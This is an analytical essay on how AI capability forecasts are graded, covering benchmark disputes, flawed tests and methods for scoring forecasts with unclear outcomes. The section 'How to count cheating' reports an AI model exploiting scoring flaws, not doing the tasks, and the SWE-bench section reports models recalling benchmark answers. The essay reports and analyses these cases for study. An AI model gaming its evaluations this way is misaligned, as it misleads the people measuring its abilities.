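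| Category | 80% task | August status | 20% task | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's win rate in Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
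| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game or visual novel of high quality | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a publishable paper for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The two clear successes are well documented. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after months of play, and Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July. AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open maths questions, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not yet explain their work well enough to write the maths paper. She considers that prediction "beaten in spirit".

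Cotra's impression is that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. Her own count gives this only limited support. By 13 August, 60% of the time between her forecast and her deadline had passed. If the chance of success is the same every day until a task falls, her probabilities imply an expected 3.1 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by that date, or 3.7 in total. If the daily chance instead climbs steadily from zero as AI improves, the expected total is 2.6. The actual count is two on a strict view, or four if the visual novel and the maths paper are included.

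So the results on the ten tasks roughly match her probabilities. She may still be right about the pace, because her impression also draws on how far AI is ahead of her expectations in mathematics, which a yes/no count doesn't measure. She also says she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI, so a faster pace on this list would not necessarily carry over to messier work.

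### Time horizons that grew too quickly

Her forecast of METR's 50% time horizon looks more clearly too slow. In January the longest horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She explains in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she raised her estimate because of signs that growth had sped up. Her median implies a doubling every five months.

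In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. One more doubling over the next ten months would reach her median. By early March she had raised her guess to over 100 hours, provided a horizon that long could be measured.

The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long and often has to guess how much time people would need. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks estimated to take people over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She had joined METR by the time she wrote this, so she knew the tests well. Her forecast could still have an odd outcome, because it is about the longest time horizon METR reports, and METR may not have hard enough tasks to measure the true one.

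Another forecaster found a similar error in his own work. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research writes that he had expected time horizons to be about 4 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks. He now thinks they are around 20 times longer, at least where the work needs few new ideas. An AI agent can write its own tests for such a task and keep correcting its program until they pass, so a bad decision along the way rarely ruins the result.

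He based this partly on two large projects that he estimates would take people 3 to 30 years. After he spent an hour or two writing guidance, the agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of that work. He did not name the projects, so nobody else can check his estimates. If he is right, a forecast of "the time horizon" can be too slow for one kind of software and about right for another, so forecasters need to specify the kind of task as well as the success rate.

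### When forecasters grade themselves

Nearly all the verdicts in this section are the forecasters' own. Forecasters know what they meant and often do work that nobody else would bother with, but they also have to judge their own unclear cases. For instance, *AI 2027* described coding agents in 2025 that take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. AI Futures Project found no especially heavy use of that kind, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because agents were working more independently. An outside judge could reasonably have given it half credit.

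The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has made about ten predictions a year since 2018 and grades them in the next edition. Of its 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Five of the 69 are about coding or agents, and the table gives their grades from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026).

| Period | Prediction | Grade |
|---|---|---|
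| 2023–24 | Self-improving agents far surpass earlier results in a complex setting, such as a major video game or tool use | Miss |
| 2024–25 | An app or website made by someone who cannot code goes viral | Hit |
| 2024–25 | A major machine-learning conference or workshop accepts a paper generated by an "AI Scientist" | Hit |
| 2025–26 | Agents make a meaningful scientific discovery from hypothesis to paper | Partial |
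| 2025–26 | A major retailer gets over 5% of online sales from purchases made by agents, and advertising spending on AI agents reaches $5 billion | Miss |

The second grade is generous. It is based on Formula Bot, which drew 100,000 visitors overnight, but its maker built it on Bubble, a tool for assembling apps without code. Its success is therefore little evidence of AI's ability to write software. The prediction also gave a place in the App Store's top 100 as its example of going viral, and the published reason for the grade includes no such ranking.

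Partial hits leave the most room for lenient grading, and State of AI Report (2026) advises readers to treat them with suspicion. Five of the ten grades in the latest round were partial hits. Accuracy is 45% if each counts as half a hit and 20% if only full hits count.

These grades can show that some forecasts were too fast, but not that any were too slow, however quickly AI advances. Nearly all the predictions are that something will happen within a year. If it doesn't, the forecast was too fast; otherwise it counts as a hit, even if the event came in the first month and went far beyond what anybody expected. The predictions also have no probabilities, so they can't be given Brier scores.

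Self-graders do not always favour themselves. AI Futures Project kept the 17% for uplift in its average even though it had a decent argument for a higher score. Outsiders can also choose convenient weights. Second Thoughts considered uplift the most important part of the scenario and stressed the 17%, while AI Futures Project stressed the 65% from the same set of grades.

A change in wording is easier to overlook. Cotra's January prediction about Slay the Spire 2 required a win rate comparable to a top player's. When she quoted it in August, she specified a top player who had played for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. AI had met neither standard, so the change did not affect the result, but it would have mattered in a closer case. The State of AI Report has a rule against editing predictions after publication, which any forecaster who grades their own predictions could easily adopt.

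The timing of a review can bias the record even if every grade is fair. Cotra returned to her time-horizon forecast ten months early because a new model had already reached half of her median, and to her ten tasks five months early because a run of mathematical results seemed to have overtaken one of them. Forecasters have no similar reason to review a forecast early when AI is on course to miss it. Early reviews will therefore tend to cover forecasts that were too slow, and the resulting posts, with titles about having underestimated AI, are the ones people remember. The *State of AI Report* avoids this bias by grading its whole list once a year.

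An outside grader can help with judging forecasts, but not with choosing which ones to grade. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions in an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and states in advance what evidence would change each grade, so readers can later hold the grader to those conditions. But someone still chose to grade this essay, and forecasts that attracted no attention, because they were dull or quietly wrong, seldom get a scorecard.

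## Milestones whose outcome is disputed

Forecasters who grade themselves must decide unclear cases themselves, and an independent judge may find those cases just as hard. Two careful people can agree on what AI systems did and still disagree about whether a milestone was reached. The dispute affects whether a forecast counts as too slow or too fast only if the forecast lies between the two disputed outcomes. If a benchmark score is 70% on one reading and 80% on another, a forecast of 60% was too slow on both, but a forecast of 75% was too fast on the first and too slow on the second.

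### What the system may be given

The Python item in the 2016 survey specified that the system "is given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work. Models such as OpenAI's Codex could write quicksort on request, but they had learned from public code that contains many copies of it. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts therefore did not count them as meeting the milestone.

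Levermore took "given" to mean what the system receives when someone sets it the task, and argued that a limit on training would have been worded "trained only on". He also read the survey's StarCraft item, in which the system is given a video of the screen, as limiting what the system sees while playing. Stein-Perlman later deferred to Levermore on the separate item about sorting long lists, where the evidence was a specialised algorithm, but still felt strongly that language models should not count for the sorting milestones.

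Levermore's reading is more natural. If "given only" applied to training, the system would have to learn Python from a few sorted lists, unless its developers built the language in by hand. A middle reading would allow training on Python code with the sorting algorithms removed. That test is coherent, but it needs a model built for the purpose, and little in the survey's wording suggests that the survey's designers intended this.

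On Levermore's reading, the median date of 2026 was about five years too late, if Alexander is right that AI reached the milestone in 2021. On the strict reading, no system has qualified even now, in 2026, so the date looks too early. The wider finding about text and code holds on both readings, because even without the Python item, AI systems had reached five of the eight milestones in that group by early 2023, when the researchers' dates implied about two.

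Whether a forecast came true can also depend on how many attempts a system is allowed. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 without specifying the number of attempts. For some of its published scores, Anthropic has its model try each repair several times in parallel and uses a scoring model to pick one answer. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an October 2025 review, counts those scores on the grounds that benchmarks measure capability, not cost. A commenter objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many attempts it had used, and that the scoring model might not work on other software projects.

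The starting value is also disputed. AI Futures Project measured progress from 72%, while *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* measured it from about 65%, the record when the scenario appeared.

| Scores counted | Starting value | Mid-2025 score | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's grading | 72% | 74.5% | 0.19 |
| Record when the scenario appeared | 65% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Parallel attempts | 70.3% | 80% | 0.66 |

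The forecast was too fast on all three measures, but the size of the error depends on which one is used. AI moved at a fifth of the expected speed by the first measure and at two-thirds by the third.

### Feasible or done

Levermore counted a task as achieved only if somebody had publicly done it with AI, but the 2016 survey asked whether a leading laboratory could build a system to do it in less than a year. The two standards give the same answer for tasks that companies want to automate, but they can differ for Angry Birds, which no leading laboratory seems to have seriously attempted.

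The researchers gave a 90% chance that it would be feasible within six years for AI to beat the best human players. This was one of their worst forecasts if "feasible" means that someone has done it, but nobody knows whether the forecast was wrong under the survey's own definition. The game seems well suited to training by trial and reward because each shot can be scored immediately, so the lack of a winning system is weak evidence that building one is hard.

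Levermore roughly estimated how much his standard mattered. He considered four milestones: Angry Birds, outplaying professional testers at Atari games, folding laundry, and winning at Go after no more practice than a human gets. He gave a 40% to 50% chance that leading laboratories would have reached two of the four by early 2023 if they had started a year earlier. He had thought about it for less than 15 minutes and gave the figure little weight.

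Even so, it weakens the finding that the researchers' forecasts for games and robots were too early. Their dates implied that about 4.1 of the ten milestones in this group would be feasible by early 2023, and Levermore counted one. Counting two more as feasible raises the total to three, and the remaining gap of about one could easily be due to chance. If all four disputed milestones were feasible, the total is five, and the forecasts were slightly too late.

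The StarCraft II milestone raises the same doubt. By 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players, though not the very best. DeepMind had limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, since a program that wins by speed alone is of little interest. Without this limit, it might well have beaten the champions. The milestone also required the system to play from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar did not do, so a sceptic could still judge the milestone unmet.

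### A benchmark that changes

*AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator at the time. On 28 July 2025, about when that forecast came due, the benchmark's makers replaced OSWorld with OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of roughly ten people spent about two months working on problems that users had reported.

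Some problems came from changes to live websites. Speedtest.net removed a button that one task depended on, and the car-rental site Budget.com began asking visitors to prove they were human. In other tasks, the checking scripts marked correct work as wrong. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but its script did not accept both ways of treating the empty line between them.

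XLANG Lab calls the new version an "in-place upgrade" and says it mostly changed the checking scripts and left the tasks alone where it could. Epoch AI, however, reports that the upgrade also changed most task instructions, and that another 10% of instructions have changed since. About 10% of tasks still rely on live web data. One is to find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor, and its checking script relies on page elements being at exact positions, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible.

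"OSWorld" in a forecast can mean the tasks as they stood when the forecaster wrote, or whatever XLANG Lab currently publishes under that name. There is no simple way to convert scores between the two. A trader on Manifold compared scores for the same models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from at most 28% on the original to about 36% on the revised version, while the score of the model behind Operator fell from 36% to about 31%.

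*Checking in on AI-2027* treats the original and repaired versions as interchangeable, partly because, it says, skilled people score around 70% on both. That argument is weak because XLANG Lab's human figure of about 72% comes from its original study, and the lab does not report retesting people on the repaired tasks.

The *AI 2027* forecast was too fast on both versions of the test. On the revised version, the best score in XLANG Lab's announcement was 60.76%. From Operator's 31% on the same version, that is 30 of the 34 points needed, a pace ratio of 0.88. An agent system built on GPT-5 passed the target on 3 October with 70%. On the original version, a commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated the best score in early October at 55.6%. The ratio from 38% is then 0.65, even with the extra weeks. The commenter first called this a huge miss, but took back the claim that growth was obviously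 too slow after learning that Operator had scored lower on the revised test.

The choice of benchmark version might change whether the median forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey was too high or too low. Eli Lifland first favoured the original benchmark, but the organisers eventually used a score of 72.6%, and traders took the ruling to mean that results on the revised version counted. Against that score, the median forecast of 60% was too low.

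Converting the score back to the original version gives a wide range. If the best system had gained as many points from the revision as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, its original score would have been about 65%. If it had gained in the same proportion as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its original score would have been 57%, and the forecast would have been slightly too fast. If it had lost in the same proportion as Operator, its original score would have been about 84%. The forecast was too slow under two of these three assumptions, so that verdict is fairly safe, but the size of the error is uncertain.

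The *OSWorld* website now presents yet another version, OSWorld 2.0, released on 26 June 2026, as the latest. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a separate and harder benchmark of 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the original. A rule that always used the latest version would have switched to tasks almost 50 times as long.

The makers of LiveCodeBench Pro keep adding new contest problems, so a forecast of "the best score in 2026" could refer to the best score on any set of problems or to the best score on the set that is current when the question closes. The Forecasting Research Institute has chosen the first reading. Under that reading, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the experts' median forecast of 14% was too low.

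If the newest set decided the outcome instead, and the best model solved only two of 15 problems, the score would be 13% and the same forecast would be almost exactly right. If the model solved only one, the forecast would have predicted faster progress than occurred.

Taking the best result from several small sets also makes a high score more likely. A model that solves 20% of such problems on average has a 16% chance of solving five or more in a set of 15. Over four independent sets, it has a 51% chance of doing so at least once. A panelist who expected one fixed test would have had no reason to allow for this.

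### A faulty test

Judged by the published scores, the 2025 survey's forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high, since the best accepted score was 80.9%. Two months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that many of the benchmark's tests were faulty. At least six software engineers had reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

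The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that only one particular way of writing the fix could pass. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. For example, one task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three.

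About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If the other 418 are sound and the record-holding model failed every flawed one, it solved about 97% of the sound problems. A forecast of 88% on a fair test would then have underestimated progress rather than overestimated it. The same is true if the model passed fewer than 37 of the flawed problems. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 passed 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If the record-holder also passed 31, it scored about 89% on the sound problems, just above the forecast.

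GPT-5.2's success on those 31 problems also suggests that scores may err in the other direction, by overstating models' skill. In one problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the project concerned. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. If models remember answers, a forecast of 88% was further from their true skill than their scores suggest.

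A scorer cannot subtract one error from the other, because OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorization adds. Later results do show that the flaws did not cap scores. Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% by September 2026, failing only 15 of 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones, through memorization or good guesses about what the tests required.

Other estimates of the fault rate are lower. Epoch AI put it at 5% to 10%, partly because every problem comes from a fix that a project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, had accepted. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports on 31 AI-written fixes, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. Maintainers would have accepted a failed fix for only one of the 27 problems.

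OpenAI and METR measured different things, which may explain why that result seems to conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. METR drew on three of the 12 projects and on models going back to mid-2024, which failed many ordinary problems for reasons other than faulty tests. METR's maintainers also applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers. They could reject a working fix for being badly written, so METR's count would miss some working fixes that the tests wrongly failed.

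METR's main finding is that about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI fixes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and would have accepted only 68% of those. METR adjusted the AI results for this strictness before arriving at the figure of about half.

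On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. If the same gap applied to the survey's outcome, 80.9% would become about 57%, and a forecast that AI could solve 88% of such problems to a maintainer's satisfaction would have been much too high. The survey asked for the benchmark score, so this does not change its resolution, but the gap matters for anyone who treats the score as the share of real software problems that AI can solve.

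The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after comments, so METR does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, by about 10 points a year. Among models that were state of the art when released, the difference was only 4 points, with a standard error of 12. A scorer should therefore be more confident that acceptance is lower than test scores than that it is rising more slowly.

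A forecast made for one benchmark does not predict how fast scores will rise on its replacement. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*.

### How to count cheating

METR has published three 50% time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how they treat runs in which the model cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Counting those runs as failures must produce the lowest figure, and counting them as successes must produce the highest. Leaving them out gives a value in between.

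Each way of scoring runs in which the model cheated has a weakness. Counting them as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out could also bias the result, because models may cheat most on tasks they find hard, in which case the remaining tasks would be easier than the full set. The highest figure, 270 hours, is also a long extrapolation, since it equals nearly seven working weeks and almost all of METR's tasks are far shorter.

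The score for Cotra's forecast depends on which of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is used. She predicted that the record time horizon would rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of 2026. If Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, it is below METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and her forecast is still open. If it is 71 hours, her forecast was too slow, with a pace ratio of 1.7 (the record grew by 1.7 times as many doublings as she predicted). If it is 270 hours, the ratio is 2.5. Her wording, "the longest horizon METR reports", fits all three estimates because METR reported each of them.

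Ren and Khoja's threshold of eight hours is safer because all three figures exceed it. The dispute can affect only forecasts between 11.3 and 270 hours, but most recent forecasts for the end of 2026 and beyond probably fall in that range.

Scorers may also disagree about what counts as cheating. Epoch AI found that a program could complete about 15% of OSWorld's tasks using only typed commands, and could replace much of the intended clicking with scripts in another 30%. The benchmark allows this, and a company that wants its spreadsheets filled in would accept it, but someone who had forecast when AI would learn to use a graphical interface could reasonably object. In another case, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit", and a faulty grading script passes any reduction, even one to 10%, which leaves the spreadsheet unreadable.

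### No agreed denominator, and forecasters who judge

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He did not say whether he meant all code worldwide, code at companies that use AI heavily, or code at Anthropic.

Whether the prediction came true depends as much on which lines are counted as on whose code is counted. Suppose that in one week a team's AI tools write 2,000 lines, of which 400 end up in the product, and its engineers write 200 lines, all of which do. AI wrote 91% of all the lines but only 67% of the lines the team kept, so the prediction came true by the first count and fell well short by the second. Under either count, it is unclear how to treat a line that AI wrote and an engineer then corrected.

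If Amodei meant all code everywhere, the forecast was almost certainly too fast, although nobody collects the figure. METR's review covered models released up to September 2025, the end of his six months, and about half of their fixes that passed the tests were not fit to merge. If he meant code at his own company, the forecast may have been close, but outside scorers can hardly judge it because only Anthropic has the data and can choose the unit of measurement.

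It is debatable who should judge whether OpenAI built its "automated research intern" on time. OpenAI had set a target of September 2026, and that month it declared that it had such a system. It defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. By that definition and OpenAI's own measurements, it met its target.

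A stricter definition might require an intern to handle a loosely described assignment, or to finish most of its work without someone stepping in to help. By that definition, OpenAI may not have met the target yet, in which case the forecast predicted it too early. OpenAI set the goal, defined the term, ran the measurements and announced the result, and it had a commercial interest in success. Its declaration could still be correct, but it is poor evidence for anyone who was not already inclined to accept it.

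AI Futures Project also graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, but it published its list of predictions and outcomes, so outsiders could recalculate the averages. They would need OpenAI's data to check the research intern milestone.

### A category that disappears

An annulled question in AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion risk from medium to high. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent gave this a 40% chance, and OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025.

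The organisers could instead have ruled "no", because OpenAI did not report a "High" rating for persuasion by the end of the year. That follows the wording, but it treats OpenAI's administrative decision to stop rating persuasion as a fact about AI. Alternatively, they could have asked whether any model in 2025 would have met the old standard for "High". That comes closest to what respondents were trying to predict, but somebody other than OpenAI would have had to do the assessment.

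| Ruling on persuasion | Average Brier score for the risk ratings | "Yes" outcomes expected | "Yes" outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annulled | 0.26 | 1.55 of 3 | 3 |
| No | 0.23 | 1.95 of 4 | 3 |
| Yes | 0.28 | 1.95 of 4 | 4 |

Under every ruling, more ratings rose than respondents expected, so the forecasts were too slow on the whole in all three rows, and the Brier score changes by only a few hundredths. Annulment has little effect here because it removes only one of four questions. The effect would be larger if companies tended to drop categories in which their models were about to reach a high rating, because annulment would then remove mainly forecasts that were too slow. One case is not enough to tell whether companies tend to do this.

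### Which disputes could reverse a verdict

The table sorts the disputed forecasts by what the choice of reading does to the verdict.

| Forecast | Verdict on one reading | Verdict on another | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code by 2026 (2016 survey) | Too slow if models may train on public code | Too fast if they may not | Reverses |
| Games and robots (2016 survey) | Too fast if somebody must have done it | About right or slightly too slow if it need only be feasible | Could reverse |
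| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | Too slow on the best set so far | Possibly too fast on the newest set | Could reverse |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 | Too fast on published scores | Possibly too slow without the flawed problems | Could reverse |
| 24-hour time horizon in 2026 | Still open if cheating counts as failure | Too slow on either higher estimate | Decides whether there is a verdict |
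| OpenAI's research intern by September 2026 | On time by OpenAI's definition | Too fast on a stricter one | Decides whether there was an error |
| 90% of code written by AI in 2025 | Too fast for all code | Unknown for code at Anthropic | Decides whether there is a verdict |
| 60% on OSWorld in 2025 | Too slow on the revised version | Probably too slow on the original | Mostly size |
| 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | Too fast on the revised version | Too fast on the original, by more | Size only |
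| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | Too fast with single attempts | Too fast with parallel attempts, by less | Size only |
| OpenAI's risk ratings in 2025 | Too slow without persuasion | Too slow with it | Size only |

A strict reading of the Python item and a score from LiveCodeBench Pro's newest set would turn forecasts that were too slow into ones that were too fast. Counting feasible games, or leaving out SWE-bench's flawed problems, would do the opposite. A scorer who always chose the strict reading, or always the lenient one, would therefore shift the overall record, even if each ruling was defensible.

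## How to score a forecast whose outcome is unclear

Several methods can score a forecast while its outcome is still in dispute, but they can give the same forecast very different scores. Take the Python item, for which the 2016 researchers' dates imply a 24% chance. Suppose a judge has considered both readings of "given only" and is 60% sure that AI reached the milestone in time. In the formulas below, f is the 24% forecast and q is the judge's 60%.

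### Annulment

The simplest method is to annul the question, so that the 24% forecast gets no score. Nobody then gains or loses from a ruling that could have gone the other way, and the judge doesn't have to estimate a probability.

Annulling a question is fair when the reason is unrelated to AI progress. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write and resolve 1,499 forecasting questions on politics, business and other news. An expert forecaster checked a random 100 and found three that needed annulment, all because the required data did not exist. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped its collection. Dropping questions like these should not bias the rest.

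Disputed milestones are usually ones that AI systems came close to, because judges can easily agree that a milestone was missed when no system came near it. A scorer who annuls every disputed milestone therefore keeps most of the clear failures and loses many of the partial successes. This lowers the apparent success rate whenever the judges' average probability that the disputed milestones were met is higher than the success rate among the others.

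Leaving out annulled questions probably has little effect on the success rate of a large platform. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, and about 30% of its yes/no questions resolve as yes. Even if all the annulled questions were like the Python example, with a 60% chance of yes, including them would raise the success rate only from 30% to 32%. But if a quarter of the items on a list of AI milestones were disputed, including them would raise the rate to nearly 38% under the same assumptions.

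Annulment also changes which forecast is best. Suppose a forecaster expects a clear success with 18% probability, a clear failure with 57% and a dispute with 25%. If the organisers annul disputes, she gets her best expected Brier or log score by stating the probability of success given that the question stands:

18 / (18 + 57) = 24%

She should say 18% if the organisers count disputes as failures and 43% if they count them as successes. Her beliefs are the same in all three cases and only the rule differs, so organisers need to announce it in advance. A scorer who later replaces the annulment with a yes-or-no ruling will penalise her for following the original rule.

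### Strict and lenient scores

A scorer can instead publish two scores. On the strict reading, AI did not reach the Python milestone, so the 24% forecast has a Brier score of 0.24² = 0.06. On the lenient reading, AI did reach it, so the score is 0.76² = 0.58. Readers can see how much the score depends on the ruling, and the judge doesn't have to decide how plausible each reading is.

The gap between the two scores is (1 − f)² − f², which simplifies to 1 − 2f, or 0.52 here. The gap is zero for a forecast of 50%, so disputes matter most for confident forecasts.

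When several items are disputed, scoring them all strictly and then all leniently may not show the full range of possible scores. Suppose two items are in dispute and the forecasts are 24% and 76%. The average score is 0.32 whether both answers are no or both are yes. But if the first answer is no and the second is yes, the average is 0.06, and with those answers reversed it is 0.58. To find the full range, the scorer has to choose the best and the worst ruling for each item separately.

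The main drawback of publishing two scores is that a far-fetched reading counts as much as a natural one. With enough disputed items, the range can become too wide to be useful.

### Expected and fractional scores

The expected score uses the judge's probability to weight the two results:

Expected score = q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f²

For the running example this is 0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.37. Multiplying out the brackets gives f² − 2qf + q. Adding and subtracting q² then splits the score into two parts:

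Expected score = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the squared difference between the forecast and the judge's probability, 0.36² = 0.13. The second part, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, depends only on the judge's probability, so it is the same for every forecaster.

Fractional resolution records the outcome as 0.6 and applies the ordinary Brier formula, so it gives only the first part. The table compares the methods for the 24% forecast and a rival forecast of 50%.

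| Method | Forecast of 24% | Forecast of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment | No score | No score |
| Strict reading | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Lenient reading | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Expected score | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Fractional resolution | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Expected and fractional scores always rank forecasters in the same order if they answered the same questions, because the two scores differ by the same amount for every forecaster. The forecast closer to q scores better. The rival's 50% beats the 24% whenever q is above 37%, the midpoint between them, so a judge who only has to rank these two forecasts can stop once it is clear whether q is above or below 37%.

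Absolute scores from the two methods should not be compared with each other. Under fractional resolution, someone who answers 60% gets a perfect score of 0 on this item, and a forecaster with many disputed items will look more accurate than one whose questions all had clear answers. Fractional resolution also distorts comparisons with a baseline. Relative to a constant 50% forecast, the skill of the 24% forecast is −0.48 with expected scores and about −12 with fractional ones.

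The expected score is therefore better for an average that also includes undisputed questions. Fractional resolution is adequate for ranking, and it suits outcomes that are a matter of degree, such as the share of a panel that votes yes. The problem hardly arises with the log score, because people usually score a fractional outcome by taking the same weighted average, which here is −0.97.

Both methods depend on the judge's estimate of 60%. Every 10 points of error in q changes this forecast's expected score by 0.05. It is also hard to check whether such a judge is well calibrated, because many disputes are never settled.

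### Several independent judges

One way to make q less arbitrary is to ask several people who have no stake in the result. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, did this with the predictions in the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions about 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. Each volunteer got the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all rate the same ones. Armstrong told them to read vague words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. He also told them to rate only a prediction's accuracy, regardless of how easy it was to make.

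The volunteers rated 42% of the statements they saw as true or weakly true, and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, gave 30% and 57%. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that Kurzweil counted himself correct on 102 of 108 (94%) or 127 of 147 (86%). The two outside groups' totals for true or weakly true differed by 12 points, but both were more than 40 points below his.

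Part of the 12-point gap may come from the procedure. The Youtopia volunteers chose which statements to rate, and most statements had only one rater. Their instructions also left out the rule to rate each statement independently of the ones around it.

The score also depends on how a judge divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer rated the first half false and the second half true. This is one success out of two if the halves are counted separately, but a failure if they are counted as a single prediction.

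Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers giving 3,078 ratings of 105 statements. Slashdot reports the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% cannot decide, 15% weakly false and 52% false. A scorer could turn such ratings into a value of q by counting the five grades as 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which gives Kurzweil an average of about 29%. His score would be 12% if only "true" counted as correct, and 34% if "weakly true" and "cannot decide" also counted as correct.

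The volunteers disagreed a good deal. The standard deviation of the ratings for a statement averaged 0.97 on the scale from 1 to 5, where an even split between "true" and "false" would give 2. On the scale from 0 to 1, 0.97 is equivalent to about 0.24. With three judges, the average rating would typically be off by about 0.14 just because of which judges were chosen, and this would change the expected score of the 24% forecast by 0.07. With the roughly 29 ratings that each statement received, the error in the average rating falls to about 0.04.

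The raters agreed unanimously on only five of Kurzweil's statements and rated all five false, so a scorer who kept only unanimous verdicts would have concluded that he got nothing right. This fits the argument against annulling forecasts with unclear outcomes, because the raters agreed more easily on failures than on successes.

More judges help only if they make different mistakes, so agreement among near-identical judges is weak evidence that a ruling is right. Bosse and colleagues used three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro to resolve their 1,499 questions, and brought in a different model when the copies disagreed. Two copies had the same instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions. The third had different instructions and disagreed with each of the other two on about 100. On their own, the three copies would have annulled none of the questions, although the expert's check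 suggests that about 4% needed it.

### Correcting for a judge's known errors

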